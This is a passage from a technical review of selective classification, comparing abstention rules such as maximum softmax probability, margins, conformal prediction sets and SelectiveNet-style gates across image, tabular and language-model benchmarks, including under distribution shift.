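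A larger held-out set would contain more errors but leave less data for training the classifier. Training the gate on the classifier's training set avoids this trade-off, but *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) warns that such methods can fail when the classifier makes few or no errors on that data. If it makes none, every right-or-wrong label is "right", and a gate that always outputs 1 fits perfectly.

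The imbalance can also be a problem on large datasets. In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) trained correctness predictors for two frozen ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. Predictors trained with three standard losses, including ConfidNet's, approved nearly all right answers and nearly all wrong ones. In one example, about 16% of the classifier's answers were wrong, and a predictor trained with ConfidNet's loss rated every wrong answer as trustworthy.

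This result may be less bad for abstention than it sounds. Luo and colleagues counted an answer as approved if its score was above 0.5, and a higher threshold might still separate right answers from wrong ones, as it can with an overconfident network's MSP. The result does show that a gate's default threshold can be useless when errors are rare. The approval rates don't show whether the gate ranks inputs better than MSP.

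SelectiveNet's gate can have the same problem. It learns from the difference between an example's loss and the selective risk. Once the network fits nearly all its training examples, their losses are close to zero, and so are the differences. The gate then has little left to learn from, although the network will still make errors on new inputs.

### Dropping the gate

Feng and colleagues trained SelectiveNet in the usual way, then ignored the gate and ranked inputs by the prediction head's MSP instead. The weights and predictions were the same under both rankings, so any difference in results had to come from the ranking.

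The experiments used ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a ResNet-34 as the body and a separate SelectiveNet for each coverage. The table gives selective risk, averaged over three training runs. The first results column is for an ordinary classifier with MSP.

| Coverage | Ordinary network, MSP | SelectiveNet, gate | SelectiveNet, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.32% | 13.77% | 13.77% |
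| 90% | 8.96% | 9.44% | 7.89% |
| 80% | 4.99% | 6.00% | 4.47% |
| 70% | 2.83% | 3.38% | 2.21% |
| 60% | 1.70% | 1.99% | 1.57% |
| 50% | 1.08% | 1.05% | 0.85% |
| 40% | 0.77% | 0.58% | 0.53% |
| 30% | 0.60% | 1.04% | 0.64% |
| 20% | 0.60% | 48.87% | 47.10% |
| 10% | 0.20% | 99.00% | 99.00% |

At 80% coverage (4,000 answered images), replacing SelectiveNet's gate with MSP cut its error rate from 6.00% to 4.47%. An ordinary network with MSP had an error rate of about 5%. SelectiveNet's training therefore reduced the error rate by about 0.5 percentage points, while its gate increased it by about 1.5. With its gate, SelectiveNet did worse than an ordinary network at every coverage from 60% to 90%.

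Feng and colleagues conclude that selective training produces a classifier that generalises better, and that the ranking should come from the classifier. A gate has its own weights, so it can fail on new inputs even when the classifier doesn't. Feng and colleagues show images that the gate accepted although the classifier was unsure and wrong, and others that it rejected although the classifier was confident and right. On other subsets of ImageNet, with 25 to 175 classes, the benefit of switching to MSP grew with the number of classes.

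The gate may also be trained on the wrong objective, cross-entropy rather than classification error. For a fixed classifier, the gate that minimises the selective loss accepts the inputs with the lowest expected cross-entropy, $-\sum_k \eta_k \log \sigma_k$. When the softmax outputs are exact, this is entropy, which can rank a riskier input above a safer one. This can't explain the gate's whole shortfall, however, because ranking by entropy on the ordinary network gave an error of 5.34% at 80% coverage, only 0.35 points worse than MSP.

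Feng and colleagues used their own implementation of SelectiveNet. On CIFAR-10 it had an error of 0.86% at 80% coverage, the same as the original in 2019, which makes it less likely that their version was worse. However, they kept the original paper's settings, which Geifman and El-Yaniv had chosen for tasks with ten classes or fewer, so a gate tuned for 100 classes might have done better.

CIFAR-10 results can't establish whether the gate helps. In Feng and colleagues' tests, an ordinary network with MSP had an error of 0.99% at 80% coverage, and SelectiveNet made about ten fewer errors per 8,000 images. Feng and colleagues consider the dataset too easy for firm conclusions, and the 2019 results relied heavily on it.

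### What did training improve?

It is less clear why SelectiveNet's classifier was better. Feng and colleagues point to its accuracy at full coverage, 86.23% against 85.68% for the ordinary network, but this is weak evidence about the network trained for 80% coverage. They trained a separate SelectiveNet for each coverage, so the 86.23% comes from one with a target of 100%. At that target, the penalty pushes every gate value towards 1, and the selective loss is almost an ordinary loss. The network trained for 80% might have a low error rate because its training concentrated on easy images.

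Geifman and El-Yaniv drew a two-dimensional map of the features of a SelectiveNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 70% coverage. Among the refused inputs, images of different classes overlapped heavily, whereas they were fairly well separated in an ordinary network. They suggest that SelectiveNet doesn't waste capacity on separating inputs it will refuse.

The network's ability to ignore some inputs may also explain the collapse at low coverage. With a target of 10%, SelectiveNet's error was 99%, the same as random guessing among 100 classes. Selecting by MSP instead of the gate didn't help, so the classifier itself had failed. Feng and colleagues suggest that when the target is so low, the network can set most gate values near zero and ignore the corresponding examples with little increase in loss. The auxiliary head, which is still trained on every example, evidently wasn't enough to prevent this.

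Two related methods, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training, use an extra abstention output instead of a gate, and they also had lower error on ImageNet100 with MSP. At 80% coverage, their errors fell from about 5.2% to about 4.5%, nearly the same as SelectiveNet's with MSP, even though the three methods learn to abstain in quite different ways. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports a similar finding for language models, where the apparent advantage of training a model to abstain mostly reflects better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

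### A frozen gate in regression

The most direct comparison between a frozen-network gate and a jointly trained one comes from regression. In *Selective Prediction Intervals*, Rubi and Katz (2026) train a network to give an estimate and an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. A SelectiveNet-style gate determines whether to release them.

Rubi and Katz compared joint training with training a gate on a frozen network that had learned to predict without one. They measured root-mean-square error at 50% coverage on 18 tabular datasets, including concrete strength and diamond prices. The frozen version was worse on 15 of the 18. Its median error was 5.6% higher, with differences ranging from 20% lower to 54% higher. Rubi and Katz conclude that joint training is essential because the gate shapes the features as well as using them.

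This is a good reason to expect less from a gate added afterwards than from SelectiveNet as a whole. But the comparison changes the predictor along with the gate, so it can't show that joint training produces a better *gate*. The jointly trained predictor concentrates on the inputs it will answer. When Rubi and Katz made their networks answer every input, selective training raised the error by a median of 4.4%, mostly because of the training objective rather than the extra heads. Geifman and El-Yaniv described this specialisation, which lowers error on accepted inputs and raises it on the rest. It would appear even if the two gates ranked inputs equally well.

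Rubi and Katz also ran a test that held the predictor fixed. They took one jointly trained network and ranked its inputs either by the gate or by interval width, refusing the widest first. Ranking by the gate gave lower errors on all 20 datasets, including two image datasets, and closed a median of 59% of the gap between ranking by interval width and a perfect ranking. Feng and colleagues found the opposite when they compared a gate with MSP on one network.

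The two results are compatible because interval width is a much weaker baseline than MSP. The network produces a wide interval when it predicts that the value will vary a lot, and a wide interval is less likely to miss the true value. As a detector of missed intervals, width had an AUROC of 0.38, which is worse than chance, while one of the gates reached 0.79. MSP directly estimates the probability that the answer is right, so a gate on a classifier has much less room to improve on it. Rubi and Katz leave a classification version to future work.

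Someone who already has a trained SelectiveNet can easily compare the two scores, because both come from the same pass through the network. The main requirement is labelled data. A few thousand labelled inputs should reliably show a difference as large as the one on ImageNet100 at 80% coverage, but a few hundred would contain too few errors.

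## Which rule makes the fewest errors at equal coverage?

A fair comparison applies every rule to the same trained network, uses the same calibration data, and has each rule answer the same share of inputs. If the networks differ, a better classifier can look like a better rule. Suppose network X is right on 96% of inputs and refuses at random, while network Y is right on 90% and half of its errors fall among the 20% of inputs it refuses. At 80% coverage, X gets 4% of its answers wrong, while Y makes 5 errors per 80 answers, or 6.25%. X makes fewer errors because its network is more accurate, even though refusing at random does nothing to reduce its error rate. Accuracy at full coverage, where neither system refuses anything, shows how much of a lead comes from the classifier.

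Comparing models at unequal coverage is just as misleading. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* illustrates this with two models. A cautious one answers only 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while a bolder one answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the cautious model gets 0.05% wrong and 4.95% right, and the bolder one gets 8% wrong and 72% right. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to refuse, since the bolder one might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%.

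Answering only when the inclusive APS set contains a single label is equivalent to thresholding MSP, so at equal coverage the two rules make exactly the same errors. Comparing MSP, the margins and learned gates requires experiments.

### Three common rivals

Most benchmarks also include Deep Gamblers, self-adaptive training and ensembles (all described by Pugnana and colleagues). Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training add a softmax output for abstention to the network's ordinary class outputs.

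Deep Gamblers treats the softmax outputs as stakes in a bet. With $\sigma_y$ for the correct class and $\sigma_\bot$ for abstention, its loss on one example is

$$-\log\left(\sigma_y + \frac{\sigma_\bot}{o}\right),$$

where $o$ is a payoff that the user fixes before training. At $o = 2$, a stake on abstention earns half as much as a stake on the correct class, but the network can't lose it. If the network gives 0.3 to the correct class and 0.6 to abstention, the loss is $-\log 0.6 \approx 0.51$, compared with 1.20 if abstention earned nothing.

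Given the true class probabilities, the best stake on abstention at $o = 2$ is $2(1 - \eta)$, where $\eta$ is the probability of the top class. If $\eta$ is below 0.5, the best choice is to stake everything on abstention. Above 0.5, the ideal abstention output therefore ranks inputs exactly as Chow's rule does. Like a perfect gate on a frozen network, it has no theoretical advantage over a perfect MSP.

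Self-adaptive training starts with each example's given label as its target. After some epochs (passes through the training data), it begins replacing the target with a weighted average of the target's previous value and the network's current output. Suppose the old target has a weight of 0.9 and the network keeps giving the labelled class a probability of only 0.2. After ten updates, the target for that class has dropped from 1 to about 0.48. The loss puts the remaining 0.52 of the weight on the abstention output, so the network learns to abstain on examples whose labels it can't fit.

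An ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and combines their outputs. Pugnana and colleagues' version averages the networks' MSPs. If two networks each assign 90% probability to different classes, their formula as written still gives a score of 0.9. Averaging the softmax outputs first and then taking the maximum would give about 0.5, which seems to reflect the disagreement better.

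### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular ones, at seven target coverages from 70% to 99%. They used the same network architecture for every method on a given dataset, though many methods train their own weights. To put easy and hard datasets on one scale, they divided each selective error rate by the error rate of always answering the most common class. The table gives the averages they report for the two best and two worst methods on each type of task, with a dash where a method wasn't among those four.

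| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% | More classes, 99% | More classes, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, average MSP | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Single network, MSP | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.615 | 0.564 | – | – |
| SELE | – | – | 0.252 | 0.217 |
| REG | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

SELE and REG are learned gates on a frozen classifier. REG predicts the classifier's loss on each input, and SELE minimises a smooth approximation of AURC. Both do poorly in this comparison, which is unfair to them because they train the classifier on only half of the training data and use the other half for the gate. The weaker classifier probably explains most of their deficit at 99% coverage, where the system abstains on almost no inputs.

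It doesn't explain why the gates gain so little from abstaining, so they also seem to rank inputs worse than MSP does. On tasks with more than two classes, going from 99% to 70% coverage cut MSP's relative error by 36% and SELE's by 14%, but did not reduce REG's. The baseline for relative error changes slightly between coverages because the mix of classes among the answered inputs changes.

The differences among the best methods are much less certain. Pugnana and colleagues ranked the methods on each dataset and tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance. The ensemble always had the best average rank, but 8 to 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best. They conclude there is no clear winner, which is fair, although plain MSP is a reasonable default for a user who needs one.

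Coverage was close enough to the target for these comparisons to be meaningful. On tasks with more than two classes, MSP's coverage was never more than two percentage points below its target.

Pugnana and colleagues also used SGR to maximise coverage under an error limit. The best method was SCROSS, which scores inputs by MSP but sets the threshold by cross-validation, so that every labelled example helps set it. At the strictest limit, a tenth of the error rate from always predicting the most common class, SCROSS covered 56% of inputs on average, compared with 48% for the ensemble. SGR's guarantee doesn't strictly apply to SCROSS, because it assumes that the deployed network scored the calibration examples, whereas SCROSS's scores come from several networks, each trained on a different part of the data.

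The benchmark includes neither a margin rule nor adaptive prediction sets. On two-class tasks, margins rank inputs in the same order as maximum softmax probability, so the two-class results for a single network also apply to margins. The results on tasks with more classes don't show whether a margin rule would have done better.

### Older benchmarks and what changed

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, by Jaeger and colleagues, is an earlier large-scale comparison of confidence scores. Rabanser and Papernot use MSP as a baseline, citing the paper's main finding that MSP is simple but often hard to beat. Traub and colleagues later compared AURC with AUGRC and showed that rankings of confidence scores can depend heavily on the metric.

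Galil and colleagues compared 523 ImageNet classifiers rather than abstention rules. Cattelan and Silva later found that maximum softmax probability (MSP) was much of the reason networks such as EfficientNet-V2-XL abstained poorly, and they fixed the problem with scores such as p-norm normalisation. MSP is therefore a weaker default for ImageNet classifiers than the older results suggest.

The older studies also disagree about calibration. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction, while Zhu and colleagues argued in 2022 that calibration may make abstention worse. Rabanser and Papernot try to resolve the disagreement by examining what keeps a classifier from reaching the oracle curve.

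### What separates a classifier from the oracle

Rabanser and Papernot define the selective-classification gap as the oracle's accuracy minus the classifier's at the same coverage. The average gap over all coverages equals E-AURC. They attribute the gap to five sources: label noise, limited model capacity, ranking error, sampling error, and a remainder that covers imperfect training and changed inputs.

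Ranking error is the part that matters for choosing a rule. Write $\eta_f(x)$ for the true probability that the network's answer to $x$ is right. Let $A$ be the inputs accepted at coverage $c$, and $A^*$ the equally large group with the highest $\eta_f$. The gap then splits exactly in two:

$$\Delta(c) = \underbrace{\text{acc}^*(c) - \mathbb{E}[\eta_f \mid A^*]}_{\text{no ranking can remove this}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\eta_f \mid A^*] - \mathbb{E}[\eta_f \mid A]}_{\text{ranking error}}$$

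Suppose a network is right on 95% of one group of inputs and 75% of another, equally large group. Its overall accuracy is 85%, so at 50% coverage the oracle makes no errors. The best possible ranking would accept the first group and be right 95% of the time. A rule whose score doesn't separate the groups accepts half of each and is right 85% of the time. That is 15 points below the oracle, and 10 of those points are ranking error, which is the most a better post-hoc rule could recover.

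If the best possible classifier would be right on 97% of the first group, then 3 of those 5 points come from label noise, which no model can remove, and the other 2 come from this network's limited capacity.

Rabanser and Papernot's own formula gives an upper limit on the gap, so its terms can't be read as shares of the gap. It averages label noise and limited capacity over the inputs that the system actually accepts, so a bad ranking raises these terms as well. Suppose the best possible classifier would be right on 80% of the second group. Label noise over the accepted inputs is then 11.5 points and limited capacity is 3.5, which together equal the full gap of 15. The formula adds another 10 points for ranking error.

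The paper's printed definition of limited capacity also needs a correction. For two classes, it is the average of $|\eta_f - \eta|$, where $\eta_f$ is the probability that the network's answer is right and $\eta$ is the probability of class 1. This difference is zero whenever the network answers "class 1", even if that answer is usually wrong. If a network always answers "class 1" when the true probability of class 1 is 30%, the gap at 30% coverage is 70 points, but the formula gives an upper limit of 30. The limit holds if the term instead measures how far $\eta_f$ falls below the best possible classifier's chance of being right.

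With Gemma 3 4B on MMLU, E-AURC was 0.107 for all questions, 0.018 for the easiest quarter and 0.316 for the noisiest quarter. A random ranking has an E-AURC of at most about 0.37 at any accuracy, so abstention hardly worked on the noisiest questions. These were chosen by how well people and language models agreed, so some may be hard rather than badly labelled. The larger Gemma 3 12B had a lower overall E-AURC, 0.082, and a higher accuracy, 74.5% compared with 59.6% for the 4B model.

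### Temperature scaling, self-adaptive training and ensembles

Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), gives the CIFAR-100 results for a small convolutional network (CNN), a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50. The table shows E-AURC, with the calibration error (the average difference between confidence and observed accuracy) in brackets. Lower is better for both. Each ensemble contains five networks.

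| Method | Small CNN | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.086 (0.142) | 0.033 (0.052) | 0.031 (0.066) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 (0.008) | 0.033 (0.045) | 0.032 (0.050) |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 (0.116) | 0.028 (0.034) | 0.028 (0.046) |
| Ensemble | 0.065 (0.019) | 0.026 (0.026) | 0.026 (0.030) |

Temperature scaling removed almost all of the small CNN's calibration error but left its E-AURC nearly unchanged. Ensembles reduced E-AURC by 16–24%, and self-adaptive training reduced it by 6–15%.

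Of the three alternatives to plain MSP, only temperature scaling keeps the classifier fixed. Self-adaptive training and ensembles also change its predictions, and E-AURC doesn't fully correct for accuracy, so part of their gain may come from more accurate predictions rather than better confidence ranking. Using a better network helped more than any of the methods. A single ResNet-18 with plain MSP had half the E-AURC of an ensemble of five small CNNs.

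Rabanser and Papernot conclude that temperature scaling can do little for abstention in general, because two inputs swap ranks only at the isolated temperatures where their confidence curves cross. But the swap lasts until the curves cross again, so a large change in temperature can reorder many pairs. That would help explain Cattelan and Silva's gains on ImageNet, which came mostly from underconfident networks. Rabanser and Papernot trained theirs with standard cross-entropy, so the CIFAR-100 result is a reliable guide to networks like those three but not to ImageNet classifiers trained by more elaborate methods.

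Some other calibration methods can harm the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot report that Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) found consistently lower AUROC after histogram binning, which creates ties, and after vector or Dirichlet scaling, which adjusts each class's logits separately.

Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network on held-out images to predict a classifier's errors from its features, to test whether those features contain information that MSP misses. On CIFAR-10, the small network learned little that MSP didn't already show. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of 196 types of car, it increasingly outperformed MSP as the classifier's training went on. It gained no such advantage over ensembles.

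That result is encouraging for gates on frozen networks, but the experiment measured the advantage by squared error. A predictor can lower its squared error by giving better-scaled probabilities, without changing how it ranks inputs by confidence. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many errors such a gate would avoid at a given coverage.

### MSP against learned methods on simulated cells

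In *CHASE*, Jhawar, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared MSP with several learned methods on videos of vesicles, cell-sized bubbles of membrane. The task is to decide whether two vesicles are still joined by a thin neck, which is often invisible in the video. They simulated ten datasets, each with 672 test sequences, and gave every method the same input features and type of network.

The first three numeric columns are averages over the ten datasets. The last column is the share of the classifier's errors that fell among the refused inputs, calculated from the first three columns by assuming that coverage was exactly 80%.

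| Method | Accuracy at full coverage | Error at 90% coverage | Error at 80% coverage | Errors refused at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.1% | 6.45% | 4.40% | 65% |
| ConfidNet | 90.1% | 6.63% | 4.51% | 64% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 89.4% | 6.71% | 4.50% | 66% |
| Ensemble | 90.5% | 5.96% | 3.82% | 68% |
| SelectiveNet | 88.3% | 8.74% | 6.62% | 55% |
| Deep Gamblers | 87.4% | 9.63% | 6.86% | 57% |

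ConfidNet and MSP have identical accuracy because ConfidNet adds a gate without changing the classifier's answers. The gate didn't reduce the error rate here; MSP's was slightly lower, though the difference is well within the variation between datasets.

SelectiveNet made about 50% more errors than MSP at 80% coverage, but its classifier was also less accurate before abstention. If it had abstained on 65% of its errors, as MSP did, its error rate would have been about 5.2%. Lower accuracy therefore explains about 0.8 points of the 2.2-point difference, and worse selection explains the rest. This fits Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the best selection mechanism comes from the classifier itself, though selective training didn't improve the classifier here.

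Jhawar and colleagues' own method trains one part of the network to predict the next video frame for joined vesicles and another to do so for separate ones. It chooses the class whose part predicts better and uses the difference in fit as the confidence score. With only two classes, this score is a logit margin. The method had 3.80% error at 80% coverage, practically the same as the ensemble.

They also trained a selector to detect errors from the same kind of competing predictions. Accuracy was the same, 91.2%, but the error rate at 80% coverage was slightly higher, at 4.03%. This is the second comparison at equal accuracy in which a plain margin did at least as well as a learned rule.

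The method's main advantage is in which inputs it refuses. About 39% of the margin's refusals were sequences that the simulator had marked as too ambiguous to judge, compared with 35% for the ensemble. A version trained with these ambiguity marks reached 48%, with an error rate of 4.25%. A higher share could help a biologist who wants to know when the evidence is insufficient, but it doesn't by itself mean fewer errors.

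### Conformal sets against simple thresholds

*From Debate to Decision* allows a more direct comparison because every rule uses the same probabilities for the same questions. Three language models discuss ten-option exam questions over four rounds, and the system averages their stated probabilities. In the final round, all three agreed on 4,020 of 4,158 questions, and 586 of those answers were wrong.

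The conformal rule, calibrated for 95% set coverage, answers if the prediction set contains one label. It uses the LAC score, not the APS score. The other rules use a fixed threshold of 0.95 on the top probability, or a threshold tuned on calibration data for either the top probability or entropy. The published refusal rates for right and wrong agreed answers imply the following figures.

| Rule | Wrong answers refused | Right answers refused | Coverage | Selective risk |
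|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal set with one label | 81.9% | 31.9% | 61% | 4.3% |
| Top probability, fixed at 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% | 66% | 4.6% |
| Top probability, tuned | 79.7% | 33.5% | 60% | 5.0% |
| Entropy, tuned | 80.0% | 35.1% | 58% | 5.0% |

The conformal rule did slightly better than the tuned thresholds, with about 13 fewer wrong answers than the tuned top-probability rule, out of roughly 2,400. The fixed threshold answered about 190 more questions than the conformal rule and made about 15 more errors. *From Debate to Decision* seems right to conclude that simple thresholds are competitive and that the conformal method's real benefits are its set-coverage guarantee and its shortlists.

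The conformal cutoffs also differ greatly between subjects. A label needs a probability of at least 26% to enter the set in mathematics, but only 0.3% in law. In law, the rule therefore accepts an agreed answer only if every alternative has a probability below 0.3%, and it refused 96% of the correct agreed answers. Choosing the cutoff for set coverage can make a rule nearly useless for giving single answers.

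### Training a language model to abstain

Researchers can also train a language model to output "I don't know". This training largely fixes the share of questions the model answers, whereas a threshold on a separate confidence score can be changed at any time. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares the two approaches by setting the threshold so that both answer the same share.

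It then splits the error rate at coverage $c$ into the effect of better answers and the effect of better refusals:

$$R(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\, G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate without abstention. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of errors that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of refused questions that the original model would have got wrong.

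For example, suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. After training, it answers 800 and refuses 200. Better answers remove 40 errors, and 140 of the 200 refused questions would have been wrong. That leaves $300 - 40 - 140 = 120$ errors in 800 answers, or 15%. The formula gives the same result: $0.375 - 0.05 - 0.25 \times 0.7 = 0.15$.

The main test used TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that scores a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL refused would have been answered wrongly. The figure was 59.5% for a threshold on the original model's log-probability for its answer, and 84.6% for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Training to abstain was therefore no better than using a good confidence score to decide which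 questions to refuse. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered its error rate by about 5 percentage points on average.

This suggests training the model only to answer correctly and adding the abstention rule afterwards. The paper calls this approach TAPS. Its confidence score comes from a probe, a small model that uses the language model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is right. At equal coverage, TAPS had an average error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other methods of training models to abstain.

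TAPS beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, a modest lead that could easily happen by chance if the two were equally good. Even if they tied, most users would be better off with TAPS because they could still change its coverage.

None of this tests MSP, a margin or APS directly. The closest equivalent of MSP is the log-probability of a written answer, which did badly, perhaps because a language model divides its probability among the many ways of wording the same answer. The probe, which is a gate on a frozen network, may be more useful for written answers than for image classification, where MSP already estimates the probability of being right fairly directly.

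### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares MSP, a margin, APS singletons and a learned gate on the same network. The vesicle experiment comes closest. With two classes, MSP, both margins and inclusive APS singletons rank inputs identically, so comparing MSP with ConfidNet on one classifier in effect covers all four types of rule. For tasks with more classes, the evidence comes from pairwise comparisons on different networks.

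The rules are easier to compare by what they require. The table leaves out the labels needed to train the original classifier. Any rule also needs held-out inputs to set a threshold for a target coverage, and labelled held-out inputs to guarantee an error rate.

| Rule | Extra labelled data | Extra training | Computing per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | None | One pass |
| Logit or probability margin | Some, to check that it beats MSP | None | One pass |
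| APS singletons | A calibration set | None | One pass and a sort of the classes |
| Gate on a frozen network | Preferably held-out examples with many errors | A small network, sometimes also a copy of the classifier's body | One pass and the gate, or two passes with a copied body |
| SelectiveNet | None | The whole network, ideally once per target coverage | One pass |
| Ensemble of five with MSP | None | Four more networks | Five passes |

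Tuning the networks in Pugnana and colleagues' benchmark took more than 15 days on some of the large datasets. The ensemble improves most consistently on a single network with MSP, but it needs five times the computation for every answer. A logit margin requires no extra computation, and a few hundred labelled examples may be enough to show whether the margin is worth using.

A SelectiveNet trained on a task with many classes would be enough for the missing experiment, because one pass through it produces every score and the APS set. Researchers could then plot each rule's risk-coverage curve for the same predictions.

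## What happens when the inputs or the mix of groups change?

A threshold suits the data that produced it. When later inputs differ from the calibration data, three separate things can fail:

- **Ranking:** wrong answers start to score as high as right ones, so no threshold separates them well.
- **Threshold:** the score may still rank inputs well, but the old cutoff now gives a different coverage or selective risk.
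- **Guarantee:** calibration data and new inputs are no longer exchangeable, so the proof no longer applies, even if the error rate happens to stay low.

Each failure can affect all four rules, with some differences.

| Rule | Ranking | Threshold | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Fails if confident errors become common | Coverage and risk both change | The binomial bound on selective risk lapses |
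| Top-two margin | Same, though rescaling all logits leaves the logit-margin order intact | Same | Same |
| APS singletons | Same as MSP for inclusive sets | Sets grow or shrink, which changes coverage | The set-coverage guarantee lapses |
| Selection gate | The gate can fail even where the classifier doesn't | Same as MSP | Same as MSP |

### When confidence stops separating right from wrong

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested MSP-style abstention on satellite and aerial images. They trained a linear classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained networks, and added simulated cloud, motion blur or sensor noise to the test images at five levels of severity. Refusing the 10% of images with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on clean images. The gain shrank towards zero as the damage increased, and for a few encoders it became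 slightly negative.

Average E-AURC rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the third level of cloud and 0.201 at the fifth. Accuracy at the fifth level was only 15%, and random ranking at that accuracy would give an E-AURC of about 0.28. Ranking by confidence was therefore still somewhat better than chance, but not by enough to be useful.

Temperature scaling fitted on clean images didn't improve calibration under cloud. For encoders pretrained on satellite imagery, the calibration error at the third level of cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. These figures measure only calibration, so they don't show whether the Gaussian process would have ranked the images better for abstention.

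*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* reports the same decline on both artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images and tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. The stronger the shift, the further the classifier fell below the oracle curve. Choosing a different score helps only a little. When Liang and colleagues added damaged ImageNet photos, the logit margin kept most of its advantage over MSP, but its AURC still rose sharply.

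### A good ranking with the wrong cutoff

AURC and AUROC can't detect a threshold failure, because neither depends on where the threshold is. *SIEVES* (2026) ran a stricter test on a learned selector for models that answer questions about images. It set one threshold using 3,695 answers from one model, then applied it unchanged to another model's answers on five other datasets. The scores transferred well in many settings, but *SIEVES* concludes that this doesn't show that the error rate is controlled on new data.

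A change in the mix of inputs alone can make a threshold miss its target. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that routes users' requests by intent, with a target of 90% accuracy on the requests it accepts. When they raised the share of out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the intents, to 30%, the old thresholds gave an accuracy of only 75.3%. The classifier treated each kind of request as before, but it received more of the kind it handles badly.

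### APS on three vision-language models

Conformal sets are a popular addition to CLIP and similar vision-language models, which work zero-shot (without training on the task). In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested APS on CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. They calibrated on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos, with a set-coverage target of 90%, and applied the thresholds unchanged to other images.

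| Test images | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photos (ImageNet-V2) | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 86.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 90.1% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Photos selected to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 81.7% | 64.9% | 73.9% |

The guarantee no longer applied in any row, but set coverage still met the target for two models on renditions. Coverage was much lower with LAC than with APS, at 77–84% on sketches and 29–45% on the photos selected to fool classifiers.

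The 86% set coverage on sketches is an average over 1,000 classes. For all three models, the sets for the worst class never contained the true label, and between 10% and 12% of classes had set coverage below 70%. With 50 sketches per class, a class with true set coverage of 90% would almost never fall that low by chance.

The failures were concentrated in classes that the models often got wrong. The set contained the true label 97–99% of the time when the top label was right, but only 65–75% of the time when it was wrong. Across classes, set coverage on sketches correlated with accuracy on sketches at about 0.7. But its correlation with accuracy, confidence or set coverage on the original photos was at most 0.19, so a user couldn't have used the photo results to identify the vulnerable classes in advance.

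Larger models didn't solve the problem. The biggest SigLIP model was right on 73% of sketches, up from 66% for the smaller one, but 11% of its classes had set coverage below 70%. Coverage can also be low for some classes without a shift. On photos of 196 types of car, with calibration and test images from the same source, CLIP reached 90% set coverage overall but 18% for its worst class.

Sharma and Dutta then tried abstention, answering only when the set had at most five labels. The table also shows results for answering only when the set had exactly one label, in which case set coverage and accuracy are the same.

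| Model | Accuracy on all sketches | Answered, up to five labels | Set coverage | Top label right | Answered, one label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48% | 47% | 88% | 69% | 18% | 89% |
| OpenCLIP | 56% | 62% | 90% | 73% | 29% | 91% |
| SigLIP | 66% | 74% | 90% | 77% | 41% | 92% |

Prediction sets that contain the correct label 88–90% of the time are useful to someone who wants a shortlist. A system that returns only the top label would be wrong on 23–31% of the sketches it accepts. Accepting only sketches whose prediction set has a single label lowers the error rate to 8–11%, but the system then refuses most sketches. None of these figures is guaranteed, because the conformal proof doesn't cover distribution shift or selection by set size.

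The ranking held up much better on sketches than on cloudy satellite images. CLIP's top label was right on 69% of the accepted sketches and, by subtraction, on about 30% of the refused ones. Small prediction sets were also more reliable than large ones, as Mehrtens and colleagues found on skin lesions.

Set size and top-class confidence (MSP) were nearly interchangeable for deciding which sketches to refuse. When Sharma and Dutta refused the same share of sketches by lowest confidence instead of largest set, set coverage differed by only about one percentage point. The accuracy of the top label was slightly higher with confidence, so a user who needs one label gains nothing from using set size. Sharma and Dutta used the exclusive version of APS, which with OpenCLIP and SigLIP gave an empty set to the 1–2% of sketches with the highest confidence.

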